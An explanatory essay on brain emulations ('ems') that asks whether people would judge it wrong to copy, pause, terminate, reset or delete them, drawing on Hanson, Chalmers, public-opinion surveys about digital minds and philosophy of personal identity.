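# Would people think it wrong to copy, terminate or reboot a digital mind?

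## What an em is, and what can be done to it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run it. If they did this well enough, the software would think and act as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits. The economist Robin Hanson calls such software an em in *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out what an economy full of ems might look like. "Digital mind" is a broader term for any mind that runs on a computer, whether or not it was copied from a brain.

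Because an em is software, whoever controls the computer it runs on could start a thousand copies of it in an afternoon, pause it for a year, erase it, or restore it to its state last Tuesday. Nobody can do these things to a human being. Would people think these acts wrong, and would that change how anyone treated ems? The answers depend largely on what each act does, and the acts are easy to confuse.

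### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, describes the work roughly as follows. While an animal is alive, researchers record its neurons firing. After its death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre through the stack of images, and people correct the software's mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neuron touches which. Modellers then give every neuron an equation. In the simplest kind, a cell adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The modellers tune the model until its neurons fire as the living cells did, and connect it to a virtual or robotic body. Running the model means repeatedly computing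 the brain's next state from its present one.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causal processes inside the brain as well as the behaviour they produce. A language model trained on a person's diary, their example, would not qualify. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

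No human em exists. Whole-brain mapping has so far reached only the fruit fly. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes a map of 166,700 neurons that took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a wiring map leaves out details such as the exact strength of each connection, so modellers have to guess or fit the rest. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. Critics pointed out that ready-made controllers in the virtual body produced the walking, and Eon's head of engineering conceded, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

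Human brains are much further off. At the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the hopeful view that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records a gloomier view, that this may happen only in the distant future or never.

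Slicing a brain destroys it, so the first ems might well have no living original. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014), calls this destructive uploading. Nobody yet knows how to build a gentler scanner, which would leave the human alive alongside the em. Chalmers calls such a pair BioDave and DigiDave.

### Saved states, instances and the six acts

At any given moment a running em is a very long list of numbers: the voltage of this neuron, the strength of that synapse. Write the whole list to storage and the result is a saved state, a file from which the em can start again exactly as it was at the moment of saving. The file would be large. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a simplified mouse brain, and the same allowance for the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain comes to between one and three petabytes. (A faithful emulation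 could need a good deal more.)

An instance is one running em. Several instances can start from the same saved state, at the same time or centuries apart. Ordinary language has no word for an instance because people never needed one, so "they killed the em" can mean either that one instance was ended while other instances or files remain, or that none remain.

The person, firm or other em that controls the hardware and the saved states is the owner. An owner can do six things.

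To copy an em, its owner loads a saved state onto more hardware and starts it. In Hanson's account, the new em begins with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the old one, and their experiences then diverge. The instance already running carries on as before and may not know about the copy. Hanson imagines an employer training one em for a job and then copying it a million times. He uses the term "spur" for a copy that is made for a short task and ends or retires when the task is done.

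**Pausing.** The owner halts the computation and keeps the state. Nothing happens for the em while it is paused, and when it resumes, its next thought follows directly on its last, whether the gap was a second or a century. Hanson's ems can also run at different speeds, so an em can be slowed instead of stopped. For a "milli-em", which runs at a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year would go by in under nine hours of its own time.

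**Termination** means the owner stops an instance for good and does not keep its latest state. Older saved states and other copies may survive.

In a **full deletion**, the owner erases every instance and every saved state, so nobody can start the em again. If a forgotten or stolen backup survives, the owner has only terminated the em, despite believing it was fully deleted.

**Rebooting from the latest state.** The owner saves the em to a file, shuts it down and starts it again from that file, perhaps on a different machine. The em's memory has no gap, just as after a pause.

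**Resetting.** The owner reboots the em from an earlier file, which erases everything it has experienced since that file was saved. Mechanically, a reset is a termination followed by a restart from an old saved state. Anyone who objects to only one of them must think that the restart makes a difference.

### Lost time

One quantity helps to compare these acts. Lost time is the stretch of an em's own experience that no surviving instance or saved state contains. In symbols, let $E$ be everything the em has experienced in all its instances, let $S$ be the set of surviving instances and saved states, and let $H(s)$ be the experience that led up to state $s$. Then

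$$L = \Big|\, E \setminus \bigcup_{s \in S} H(s) \,\Big|$$

where the bars stand for length, measured in the em's own hours.

Suppose an owner saves an em at 09:00 and lets it run until 17:00 at ordinary human speed, with no other copies anywhere.

| What the owner does at 17:00 | What is left | Lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the em and later resumes it | One instance that remembers the day | None |
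| Saves it and reboots it from that file | One instance that remembers the day | None |
| Terminates it and keeps the 09:00 file | A file, with nobody running | 8 hours |
| Resets it to 09:00 | One instance that takes it to be morning | 8 hours |
| Terminates it and erases every file | Nothing | The whole life |

Copying adds a case that the table leaves out. If the owner starts two instances from the 09:00 file and terminates one at 17:00, that instance's memories of those eight hours are lost, even though the other instance ran during the same hours and has its own memories of them.

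The hours lost in a reset are hours of experience, so a faster em loses more. Hanson's "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, so resetting it at 17:00 would erase a working day of 8,000 hours, or about eleven months. But Hanson reckons that ems could afford to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own time. If storage were that cheap, a crash need never erase more than five minutes, and any larger loss would come from somebody's decision about which file to keep or load.

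Lost time is a narrow measure. It covers only experience that has already happened, and it leaves out the future that an em misses and any fear or pain it went through before the end. Termination and reset come out equal in the table, though an em is still running after a reset and none is after a termination. A pause that never ends counts as no loss, though the em never has another thought. The measure also counts only files and instances, so it ignores what BioDave, if he is alive, still remembers after a full deletion, which is everything up to the scan.

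### Harm, and what people take for harm

Whether an act harms an em depends on whether the em is conscious and whether it survives the act. Philosophers disagree about whether an em could be conscious. On biological theories of consciousness, no computer can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough, whatever it runs on. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He also considers whether you would survive if you were destroyed but a perfect duplicate of you lived on. Those he calls optimists would say that you survive and those he calls pessimists would say that you die, and he is unsure which view is right.

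Psychologists could use a questionnaire to find out whether people would *think* the act harms the em, even if philosophers never settled whether it does. People could believe in a harm that doesn't exist or overlook one that does. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious, though he grants that all those people could logically be mistaken. If Mineault is right, some people have already made that kind of mistake about virtual flies. After the male fly map came out, people on social media posted simulated flies that played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Some onlookers described unease, and one Reddit user suggested that the fly was being tortured. Mineault replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that nobody is tormenting them. Whether or not it is well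 founded, such unease might lead somebody to switch a program off or decline to start it.

Harming someone also differs from wronging them. Harm leaves a person worse off, while a wrong gives them a fair complaint about how they were treated. A boxer who wins a clean fight harms his opponent without wronging him, and a lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her even if she never suffers for it. Similarly, an em that agrees in the morning to have its day reset may lose something of value that evening and still have no complaint. An em whose owner copies it against its will has a complaint even if the copy goes on to have a good life. (Hanson expects ems who can veto copies to feel a stronger ownership of their existence.) Moral reluctance, the unwillingness to do something to a being because it would harm or wrong that being, can come from either concern.

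### Whose reluctance, and how it could protect an em

Three groups could decide not to copy, terminate or reboot an em. The first is biological humans, who might own ems. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of the em economy, and thinks slavery possible there but hardly profitable, since free ems would already work for little more than the cost of running them. He and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan disagree about how human owners would behave. Ems might also manage other ems. An em manager would know what it is like to be an em, but it might still not be gentle, since it comes from a world where, on Hanson's forecast, most ems are temporary copies that somebody deletes after a short task. Finally, ems would decide about their own copies. An em who starts a spur, one of these temporary copies, in the morning is planning for someone who shares all its memories up to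 that minute, and it must expect that one of the two who wake up will be the spur.

For any of these groups, reluctance makes a difference to an em only if four conditions hold. People have to see the em as something that can be harmed. They have to count the particular act as a harm, and someone who would never torture an em may see nothing wrong with resetting it. They have to act on that judgment even when doing so is somewhat expensive or inconvenient. Finally, they must not be outweighed by people who aren't moved to act.

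Some people drop out at each step. If four in five passed the first, and the same share of those remaining passed the second and then the third, only about half would hold back ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The last step is harder to quantify because ems are so easy to copy. A brutal human employer can mistreat only the people who work for him, but an owner with no qualms and a single saved state could run as many instances as his hardware allowed. The share of ems owned by such people might therefore be far larger than their share of all owners.

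## Whether people would see an em as something that can be harmed

Nobody can observe another being's pain directly, so people judge from signs such as a flinch, a cry or a face that looks like their own. Psychologists call this mind perception and usually divide it in two. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure and fear. Agency is the capacity to plan, decide and act. Most people would credit a newborn baby with plenty of experience and hardly any agency, and a chess program with the reverse. Whether a being seems harmable depends mostly on how much experience people think it has, which is why they worry about hurting a baby but not a chess program.

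So far, people have seen machines as more able to think than to feel. In 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked a representative sample of US adults what mental capacities existing AIs had. On scales from 0 to 100, respondents gave AIs an average of 63 for being analytic and 51 for being rational, but only 34 each for having emotions and having feelings, according to *Artificial intelligence, morality, and sentience (AIMS) survey*. If people see ems the same way, they will expect an em to be clever but doubt that it can suffer.

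### The signs an em would give

An em would behave like the person whose brain it was modelled on, and that would make it easier than other software to see as something that can be harmed. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reviews psychology experiments that tested many of the relevant traits in robots. Lee and colleagues found that people gave a robot more moral consideration when they read that it could feel, but not when they read that it could think and reflect. Riek and colleagues found that people empathised more with robots that looked more human. Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated more to switch off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one.

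Some of the same signs can also make people uneasy. Gray and Wegner traced the creepiness of human-like machines to the impression that they have emotions. Złotowski and colleagues found that people felt more uneasy about robots that acted on their own, partly because these robots seemed to threaten jobs and human uniqueness. Ems that could do any human job would give people plenty of reason for that unease.

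Ladak and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,163 American adults to find out which signs matter most. They showed each person 13 pairs of "artificial beings", a term they defined broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains, and asked which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. They varied the descriptions at random to estimate how much each feature shifted people's choices.

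| Feature of the being | Change in how often people picked it as more wrong to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 points |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions in others | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
| Has a human-like physical body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | +11.3 |
| Acts without human control | +10.6 |
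| Runs a complex program | +9.1 |
| Works for a business rather than as a companion | −9.9 |

Most rows compare a being that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that lacks it altogether. The row for a human-like body compares it with no body; a robot-like body added only 6.6 points.

Four of the top five features concern how the being treats others. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and save their concern for those that seem to mean well. An em copied from a kind person should do well by that standard. Its job would count against it, however, because most of the ems in Hanson's forecast exist to work. If the effects simply add up, an em with a human-like body that lives as somebody's companion has an advantage of about 26 points over the same em with no body and an office job. (An em would more often have a virtual body than a physical one, and the experiment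 did not include that case.)

These figures rank beings against one another but don't measure how much concern people had for any one of them. Respondents had to pick one from each pair, even if they thought it was fine to smash any machine.

An em that works out of sight gives far fewer signs of what it feels. If an em checks invoices all day and its owner receives a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet won't show whether the em is bored, anxious or proud of its work. Differences in speed would make an em's feelings even harder to notice. A human who spent a minute asking a kilo-em how it was feeling would keep it waiting for almost 17 hours of its own time. A milli-em would take more than an hour to complete a four-second smile. Most owners would probably deal with such ems through reports and summaries, as they would with any other program.

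A saved state does nothing until somebody loads it, so it gives no sign that it can be harmed. To see harm in erasing it, a person would have to think about somebody who isn't there. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* describes how Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who had worked on computer simulations of neural networks, switched off his office computer one evening and realised that he was deleting a simulated network. He wondered whether he was killing something, a question few people would have asked. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

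### How much concern a copied brain attracts

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of the American public. The survey had 3,500 respondents across three rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023. They rated their moral concern for 11 types of AI on a five-point scale. In 2023, "exact digital copies of human brains", which are very like ems, had the highest average rating of the 11, at 3.43, up slightly from 3.33 in 2021.

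*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the next wave, from late 2024. Among 1,099 adults recruited by the polling firm Ipsos and similar panels to match the US population, moral concern averaged 2.94 across types of AI. When asked whether sentient AIs, meaning AIs able to feel, were possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure.

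Many people would protect a machine if they believed it could feel. In the 2021 wave, about 82% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately hurt them, and 68% agreed that they should be protected from physical damage they hadn't consented to. Both questions were about AIs already assumed to be sentient, but an em's owner, or a voter deciding what owners may do, would first have to decide whether the em was sentient.

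People are much more doubtful on that point. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 participants. The psychologist Lucius Caviola, who worked on them with Ali Ladak, describes the main one in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in the year 2100 and getting to know a new colleague, Emma, over an hour-long video call. She was friendly, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and her dreams. Participants then learned that she was an AI built to be indistinguishable from a human, and were asked to rate from 0 to 100 the extent to which she had real feelings.

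People put the human close to 100, a chimpanzee a little lower, an ant at perhaps 45 and ChatGPT at perhaps 10. (These are Caviola's rough figures from memory.) Emma came out only just above ChatGPT. Other groups of participants read versions of the story that gave her more and more in her favour:

- All the experts agree that Emma is conscious. Her rating rose, but stayed well below the ant's.
- Participants also see her every day for a year and form a strong bond with her. Her rating rose a little further.
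- She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain, with every neuron and synapse simulated. This put her very slightly below the ant.
- She also has a robotic body with human-like skin and hair. Now she was level with the ant.

The brain copy is the closest of these to an em, but it received its rating with a year of friendship and the unanimous backing of an expert panel. Because the researchers added the features cumulatively, these groups don't show how a brain copy would rate without the others. An em that nobody had befriended might well rate lower.

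In the last version, Emma has been a close friend since childhood. Surgeons replace her brain neuron by neuron with chips that do the same job, and at every step she confirms that she feels the same. She keeps her own body. This raised her rating more than anything else, but her average rating was still closer to the ant's than to the chimpanzee's.

This result is awkward for Chalmers, who expects that few people will seriously doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains. Emma's friends had about the best evidence anyone could have, and on average they still doubted that she was conscious. But the friendships were imaginary, and Caviola himself warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, especially about technology that doesn't exist yet. Will Millership, one of the podcast's hosts, suspected that people who had really known Emma for a year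 would find it much harder to shut her down than to squash an ant. That seems likely to me, and almost anyone who has sat with an ageing pet would expect it, but no experiment on ems can settle it yet.

A copied brain can top the AIMS list and still rate no higher than an ant, partly because AIMS respondents compared AIs only with other AIs. People may care more about a copied brain than about other AIs and still care little about it. Rating scales can also inflate scores for doubtful cases. The psychologist Clara Colombatto found that 67% of Americans ascribe some consciousness to language models, but Caviola replies, in the PRISM interview, that anyone slightly unsure will pick a number slightly above zero. A rating of 10 is weak evidence of belief if an ant gets 45.

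The choice of respondents may matter too. Many studies of digital minds recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to the Ipsos sample. Moral concern for AIs averaged 2.51 among the Prolific users and 2.94 in the Ipsos sample, and differences in age, politics and other characteristics explained only about 4% of the gap. Experiments that rely on Prolific may therefore somewhat understate the public's moral concern. However, the gap is less than half a point on a five-point scale, and a change of that size would hardly raise Emma from the ant's level to the chimpanzee's.

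The averages also hide much disagreement. An average of 40 could mean that everyone thinks Emma feels a little, or that half the population rates her at 80 and the other half at zero. Caviola says that many participants gave quite high ratings, while many others gave ratings near the bottom whatever they read about her. How an em was treated would therefore depend heavily on which group the owner of its hardware belonged to.

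### Disapproving of uploading

Another group of studies seems to bear on ems even more directly, because its story is about a human mind moving into a computer. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. Hanson quotes the story in a blog post, *Today, Ems Seem Unnatural*. A scientist injects himself with nano-machines, which replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down and his body falls limp to the floor. Then he wakes up inside the computer. Participants said how strongly they condemned what he had done.

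Participants condemned the scientist about equally whether his mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. It also didn't matter whether it was his heart or his brain that stopped, or whether they learned how the change felt to him afterwards.

The participants' own attitudes mattered more. Those who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned the upload more. Those who feared death, condemned suicide or knew a lot of science fiction were more accepting. In a later study of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, people were least likely to approve if they believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered.

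In a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that the link with sexual disgust arises because digital copies reproduce by division, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. He later told PsyPost, in *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the same result but still could not explain it.

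None of these studies measured concern for the upload. Participants judged a man for uploading himself, but nobody asked them whether it would be wrong to delete the upload afterwards. People's views on uploading don't necessarily show whether they would care about the upload. One person might condemn uploading because it traps a human being inside a machine, and be horrified if that human being were mistreated. Another might condemn it because the soul stays behind, and see no more harm in deleting the upload than in deleting a photograph. A third might approve of uploading without considering what happens to the upload.

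Studies of how a being's body affects people's judgments give some evidence that disapproval of making an em and concern for the em are different reactions. A human-like body made a clear difference when Ladak and colleagues asked which being it would be worse to harm. But when Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge the upload, people rated uploading to an android no better than uploading to a desktop computer. The designs differ too much for a strict comparison, but we would expect this contrast if the two reactions had different causes.

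The only hint of concern for ems comes from people who fear death or condemn suicide. People who fear death have little reason to welcome uploading unless they think the person survives it, and a survivor can be hurt. People who condemn suicide should have condemned the scientist more than others did if they thought he had killed himself and left a clever program behind.

### Hanson and the test-tube babies

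Hanson takes Laakasuo's results to show that ems simply seem unnatural to ordinary people, who are not much troubled by the thought that scanning kills the original or that the em might be an unconscious zombie. People once had the same reaction to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In 1974 James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, warned a committee of Congress that all hell would break loose. More than four million IVF births later, most of the fuss has gone. Hanson expects ems to seem less unnatural too once they are commonplace.

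His point about disgust is plausible. Science fiction readers, who have often met uploaded minds in stories, approve of uploading more than others do. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes a passage of the paper saying that older people condemn uploading more than younger people do. Laakasuo and colleagues take this as a sign that growing up with such ideas in books and films makes a difference. But people who already like the idea of uploading may be more likely to read science fiction.

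His claim about zombies is weaker, because in the story the scientist wakes up inside the computer. Participants who accepted the story had already accepted that the em was conscious. Their answers therefore cannot show that people would take an em's consciousness for granted in real life, and Emma's ratings suggest that people would not.

The comparison with IVF has a further problem. IVF produces babies, and everyone already believed that babies could be hurt, so once the disgust at the procedure faded, people cared about these babies as they would any others. If disgust at ems faded, people might care about them roughly as much as they care about an ant. IVF also made frozen embryos common, and these are a closer match for saved states, because they are inactive in storage and each might become somebody. People still disagree about whether it is wrong to throw an embryo away, even after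 IVF has produced millions of healthy children. They could likewise become so used to ems that they didn't mind them existing or being deleted.

### What familiarity might do

The 2024 AIMS data offer a rough test of whether familiarity with AI raises moral concern for it, and the results are mixed. Respondents who read and watched more about robots and AI tended to show more concern. But the Prolific sample showed less concern than the Ipsos sample, even though its members had far more experience with AI (64% had held a conversation with a robot or an AI, against 29%). Prolific users were also less likely to believe that sentient AIs already existed (11% against 17%). Pauketat and colleagues think that factors they did not measure account for most of the difference in concern, so it can't safely be attributed to experience with AI. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that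 people come to care about digital minds as they get used to them.

The type of contact probably matters. Someone who talks to the same em every evening sees its emotion, humour and goodwill, the features that counted for most in Ladak and colleagues' experiment. If a person instead rents ten thousand ems to process insurance claims, they deal with them mainly as a monthly expense. Both people would get used to ems, but only the first has much reason to see them as people.

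Sandberg thinks that philosophers could finally ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. The public may be harder to persuade. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a test in which people's average rating of an AI's sentience rose from 9.5 to 15.1 when the AI explicitly claimed to be sentient, which is still very low. An em's claim to be sentient should count for more than a chatbot's, because the em would be reporting on a working copy of a brain, while the chatbot has learned from what humans write. But by the time ems arrive, people may have spent decades hearing chatbots claim to have feelings, and many will have learned to ignore such claims.

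Some people may instead come to believe that AI systems have minds. The philosopher Henry Shevlin notes in *Behaviourism's Revenge* that users increasingly attribute minds to these systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely, and that companion services have strengthened the trend. If people already love their chatbots when ems arrive, they will need little persuading that an em can be harmed.

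### Where public belief might settle

In the survey for *Futures with Digital Minds*, 51 experts estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created. The median answer was 60%. The experts surveyed thought people would be swayed by friendly and expressive behaviour, by emotional or romantic attachment and by excited media coverage. Several noted that digital minds, unlike animals, could argue their own case in human language.

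If 60% of citizens believed in digital minds, that would be a big change, since Caviola says only about 23% of ordinary people now think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. But two in five would still deny that any digital mind existed, a decade after the first one appeared. The experts were also forecasting belief in digital minds of any sort, and someone could accept that a famous em who gives interviews is conscious yet feel nothing for the ems that check invoices.

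In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) draw on the history of attitudes to animals and argue that psychological, social and economic factors all shape what people believe about AI consciousness. A firm that ends a thousand spurs every evening would find it convenient to believe that spurs feel nothing, and its customers might too. A firm that sells em companions would want its customers to believe that ems do feel. Sandberg doubts that people will ever agree on whether software can suffer. He recommends treating emulations as though they can, but that advice will mostly appeal to people who already think they might.

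All of this evidence comes from biological humans, and most of it from Americans. Ems who manage other ems, or who copy themselves, would be judging from a different position. They could hardly believe that no software feels anything, since they would be software themselves and would remember feeling pain and fear. An em manager who wanted to believe that its staff could not suffer would have to explain why it could suffer and they could not.

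## Whether making a copy harms anyone

Someone who accepts that ems can suffer may still see nothing wrong with copying one. The em that was already running carries on as before, and no one loses memories or time. If copying harms anyone, it must harm the em or human whose mind the owner copied, the copy itself, or another copy that was already running.

### What the person copied could lose

Suppose a firm copies an em called Ana without asking her and sets the copy to work on another machine. The copy knows her passwords, her opinion of her manager and everything her sister ever told her in confidence, and the firm can question it about all of this, though Ana may never find out. Her sister might also have grounds for complaint. If the firm is about to negotiate Ana's pay, it could test a thousand offers, each on a separate copy, and then make Ana the lowest offer that a copy accepted.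 A thief who stole a saved state of Ana could also question copies of her or test offers on them.

Ana might also lose income. If she was the only em who could repair a certain kind of turbine, she could charge a high price, but now her copy can do the same work. Each new copy also competes with the copies already running, because it has exactly the same skills. People don't usually think that a baker wrongs the baker next door by opening a shop, but they might see a wrong if someone had created the new baker by copying the first one's brain.

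Relationships are harder to share than work. If ten copies of a father remember the same daughter, and she has one day a week free to see one of them, each copy sees her about five times a year, and less often if more copies are made.

One way to settle such disputes is to favour whoever existed first. Chalmers thinks it natural to hold that BioDave, the surviving human, keeps Dave's possessions and friends, while DigiDave has some rights but no claim to these. This protects the person copied but not the copy. DigiDave remembers earning the money and making the friends, and he would lose both through no fault of his own. The rule also doesn't help when an owner starts two instances from one file at the same moment, since neither came first.

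Ordinary people may not favour the original so strongly. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked 1,525 Americans to imagine a transporter accident that split them into two people and divided five things between the two: body, personality, memories, friends and possessions. In the first study, participants allocated $100,000 of insurance money between the two people, most commonly in equal shares. In the second, they had to leave an inheritance to one of them. Having the memories multiplied a recipient's odds of being chosen by about 9.5, having the personality by 3.7, and having the body by 1.6. Possessions made no reliable difference.

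An exact copy has all the original's memories and personality. If those weights also apply to copies, a human original would have only one small advantage over the copy, the body, and an em would not have even that. So Ana might have good reason to fear for her inheritance.

Even if the original lost nothing by being copied, she could still complain that nobody asked her. How far her consent would have justified the copying depends on whether the copy is her or someone else.

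### Who the copy is

Philosophers have given four main answers, and each has different consequences for copying without consent.

**Only the original continues.** Biological theories of identity, as Chalmers describes them, hold that a person survives only if their brain or body does. On these theories, a human original stays the same person and the em is somebody else. A similar view about copies of ems would have to tie each em to one running process. Bryan Caplan takes this side in a 2009 Econlib post. He recalls asking Hanson whether Caplan would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew off his biological head with a shotgun. Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller." Caplan thought this absurd. One reader agreed with him and added that an impostor who took over his life would make his death worse.

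On Caplan's view, a firm that copies Ana without asking exposes her secrets to a stranger and creates a new person who has agreed to nothing. Asking Ana first would deal only with her own complaint, because she can't consent for the copy, just as parents can't consent for a child they haven't yet conceived.

**Both continue.** Hanson's reply suggests something like this, with one person spread over two bodies. Psychological theories, which hold that people survive through their memories and character, also make this view appealing, because both successors have Ana's memories and character. If both are Ana, copying her without consent is like sending her to work in another city without asking. The person who has to do the new job existed beforehand and could have refused it if asked. If Ana did agree to be copied, the copy agreed too and remembers agreeing.

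Saying that both are the same person as the earlier Ana creates a logical problem, because they would then have to be the same person as each other. But one can be asleep while the other is at work, and pinching one doesn't hurt the other.

**Neither continues.** Woike and colleagues explain the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that a person continues as whichever later being is closest to them, provided that being is close enough and clearly closer than any rival. If two candidates tie, Nozick thinks it most plausible that the original person no longer exists. If an owner shuts Ana down and starts one new instance from her latest file, Ana survives. If the owner starts two, she might not, and copying her without consent would be about as serious as killing her. An instance that had been running all along would probably break the tie, since Nozick allows that a small difference, such as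 which candidate came first, could be enough.

Chalmers points out that many people dislike how this theory can make Ana's survival on one machine depend on whether somebody has switched on another.

**Identity is not what matters.** The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans him on Earth without hurting him and builds a replica on Mars. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, quote his reason for thinking the replica is somebody else: "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing." But Parfit also thought that being the same person matters less than people assume, and that survival matters because of a relation he called R, which consists of connected memories, intentions and character with the right kind of cause. Before the copying, Ana stands in this relation to both of her successors, so she has reason to care about each of them much as she would care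 about her own future, even if she is identical to neither. Copying her without consent commits someone she has reason to care about in this way to a life she didn't choose.

Chalmers considers this the best reply open to people who think they could survive uploading. He adds that it raises the uncomfortable question of whether DigiDave should have the same rights as BioDave. Professional philosophers are far from agreeing on what counts as survival. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 931 of them considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. About 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

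### A copy made to end at five o'clock

Suppose an owner starts a copy of Ana at nine to check invoices, on the condition that the copy ends at five. The work is dull, but the day is worth having overall. When the copy complains, the owner answers that it would not have existed without the invoices, so it has gained a day and lost nothing.

This is an instance of the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out three beliefs that seem right separately but cannot all be true. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The second is that giving someone a flawed life that is still worth having does not make them worse off if they would otherwise never have existed. The third is that some acts of this kind are wrong.

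The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave for $50,000. Without the contract, they would have had no child, or would very probably have conceived a different one, since conceiving at a slightly different moment brings together a different egg and sperm. So if the slave's life is worth living, the contract has not left that child worse off. Kavka still calls the couple's actions outrageous, and few readers would disagree.

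The owner's answer works only if the copy's day is worth having. If the copy spends eight hours in terror, it would have been better off not existing, and we can say the owner harmed it without relying on a special theory.

One reply to the case of the bearable day is to accept the owner's conclusion that nothing wrong has happened. Another is to give up the first belief and hold that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. On this view, perhaps the owner should have made a copy with a longer and better life instead. That would make the owner's act wrong, but it would not give the copy a complaint of its own.

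A third reply is that creators can wrong those they create without leaving them worse off. Magnusson (2019) describes why this appeals to people in the case of children. Having a child in bad conditions seems, in John Stuart Mill's phrase, like "a crime against that being", but asking whether the child is better or worse off cannot explain what the crime is. Rights might explain it, since a child has a right not to be a slave, and Kavka's couple create the child knowing that someone will violate that right. The copy of Ana starts life as an adult with plans for next week. If it has a right to go on living, the owner created it intending to violate that right at five o'clock.

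A defender of the owner could point out that nobody can ask a child for consent before it is conceived, but the owner can ask Ana at five to nine, before copying her. If she agrees, the copy will remember agreeing, which is about as close to advance consent as any created being could come. The copy might still object that when it agreed, it was imagining spending the evening on the other machine.

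But appealing to Ana's consent fits badly with the claim that the copy owes the owner its existence. If the copy is Ana, she existed before the owner did anything. The copying adds a day of invoices to the ordinary Tuesday she would have had anyway, and we can ask whether that is better or worse for her. If the copy is somebody new, the owner can say that it would not otherwise have existed, but then the consent came from somebody else. Parfit's view probably doesn't let the owner make both claims, because if the link between Ana and the copy is close enough for her consent to cover the copy, it is presumably also close enough for a bad day to count as something done to her.

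Saved states also weaken the owner's claim that it was this or nothing. Kavka's couple could not have waited a year and had the same child, except in theory by using frozen eggs, sperm or embryos, as the encyclopedia notes. Ana's owner could have loaded the same file onto the same machine at nine and given the copy more interesting work, or let it run past five. The claim describes only what the owner was willing to pay for. Once the copy is running, there is someone who can be better or worse off. The non-identity problem may defeat a complaint about being started, but not one about cruel treatment while running. Ending the copy at five is a separate act, done to someone who already exists.

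Many people who have never heard of Kavka would probably find this point compelling. For example, no one would accept a father's claim that his son has no right to complain about beatings because he was conceived only to be beaten.

### Whether identical runs count twice

So far each copy has counted as one possible victim. That is less obviously right if copies have exactly the same experiences. A firm might run an em on three machines at once, with identical inputs, so that a fault in one doesn't spoil the work. If the em has a headache, it is unclear whether there are three headaches or one.

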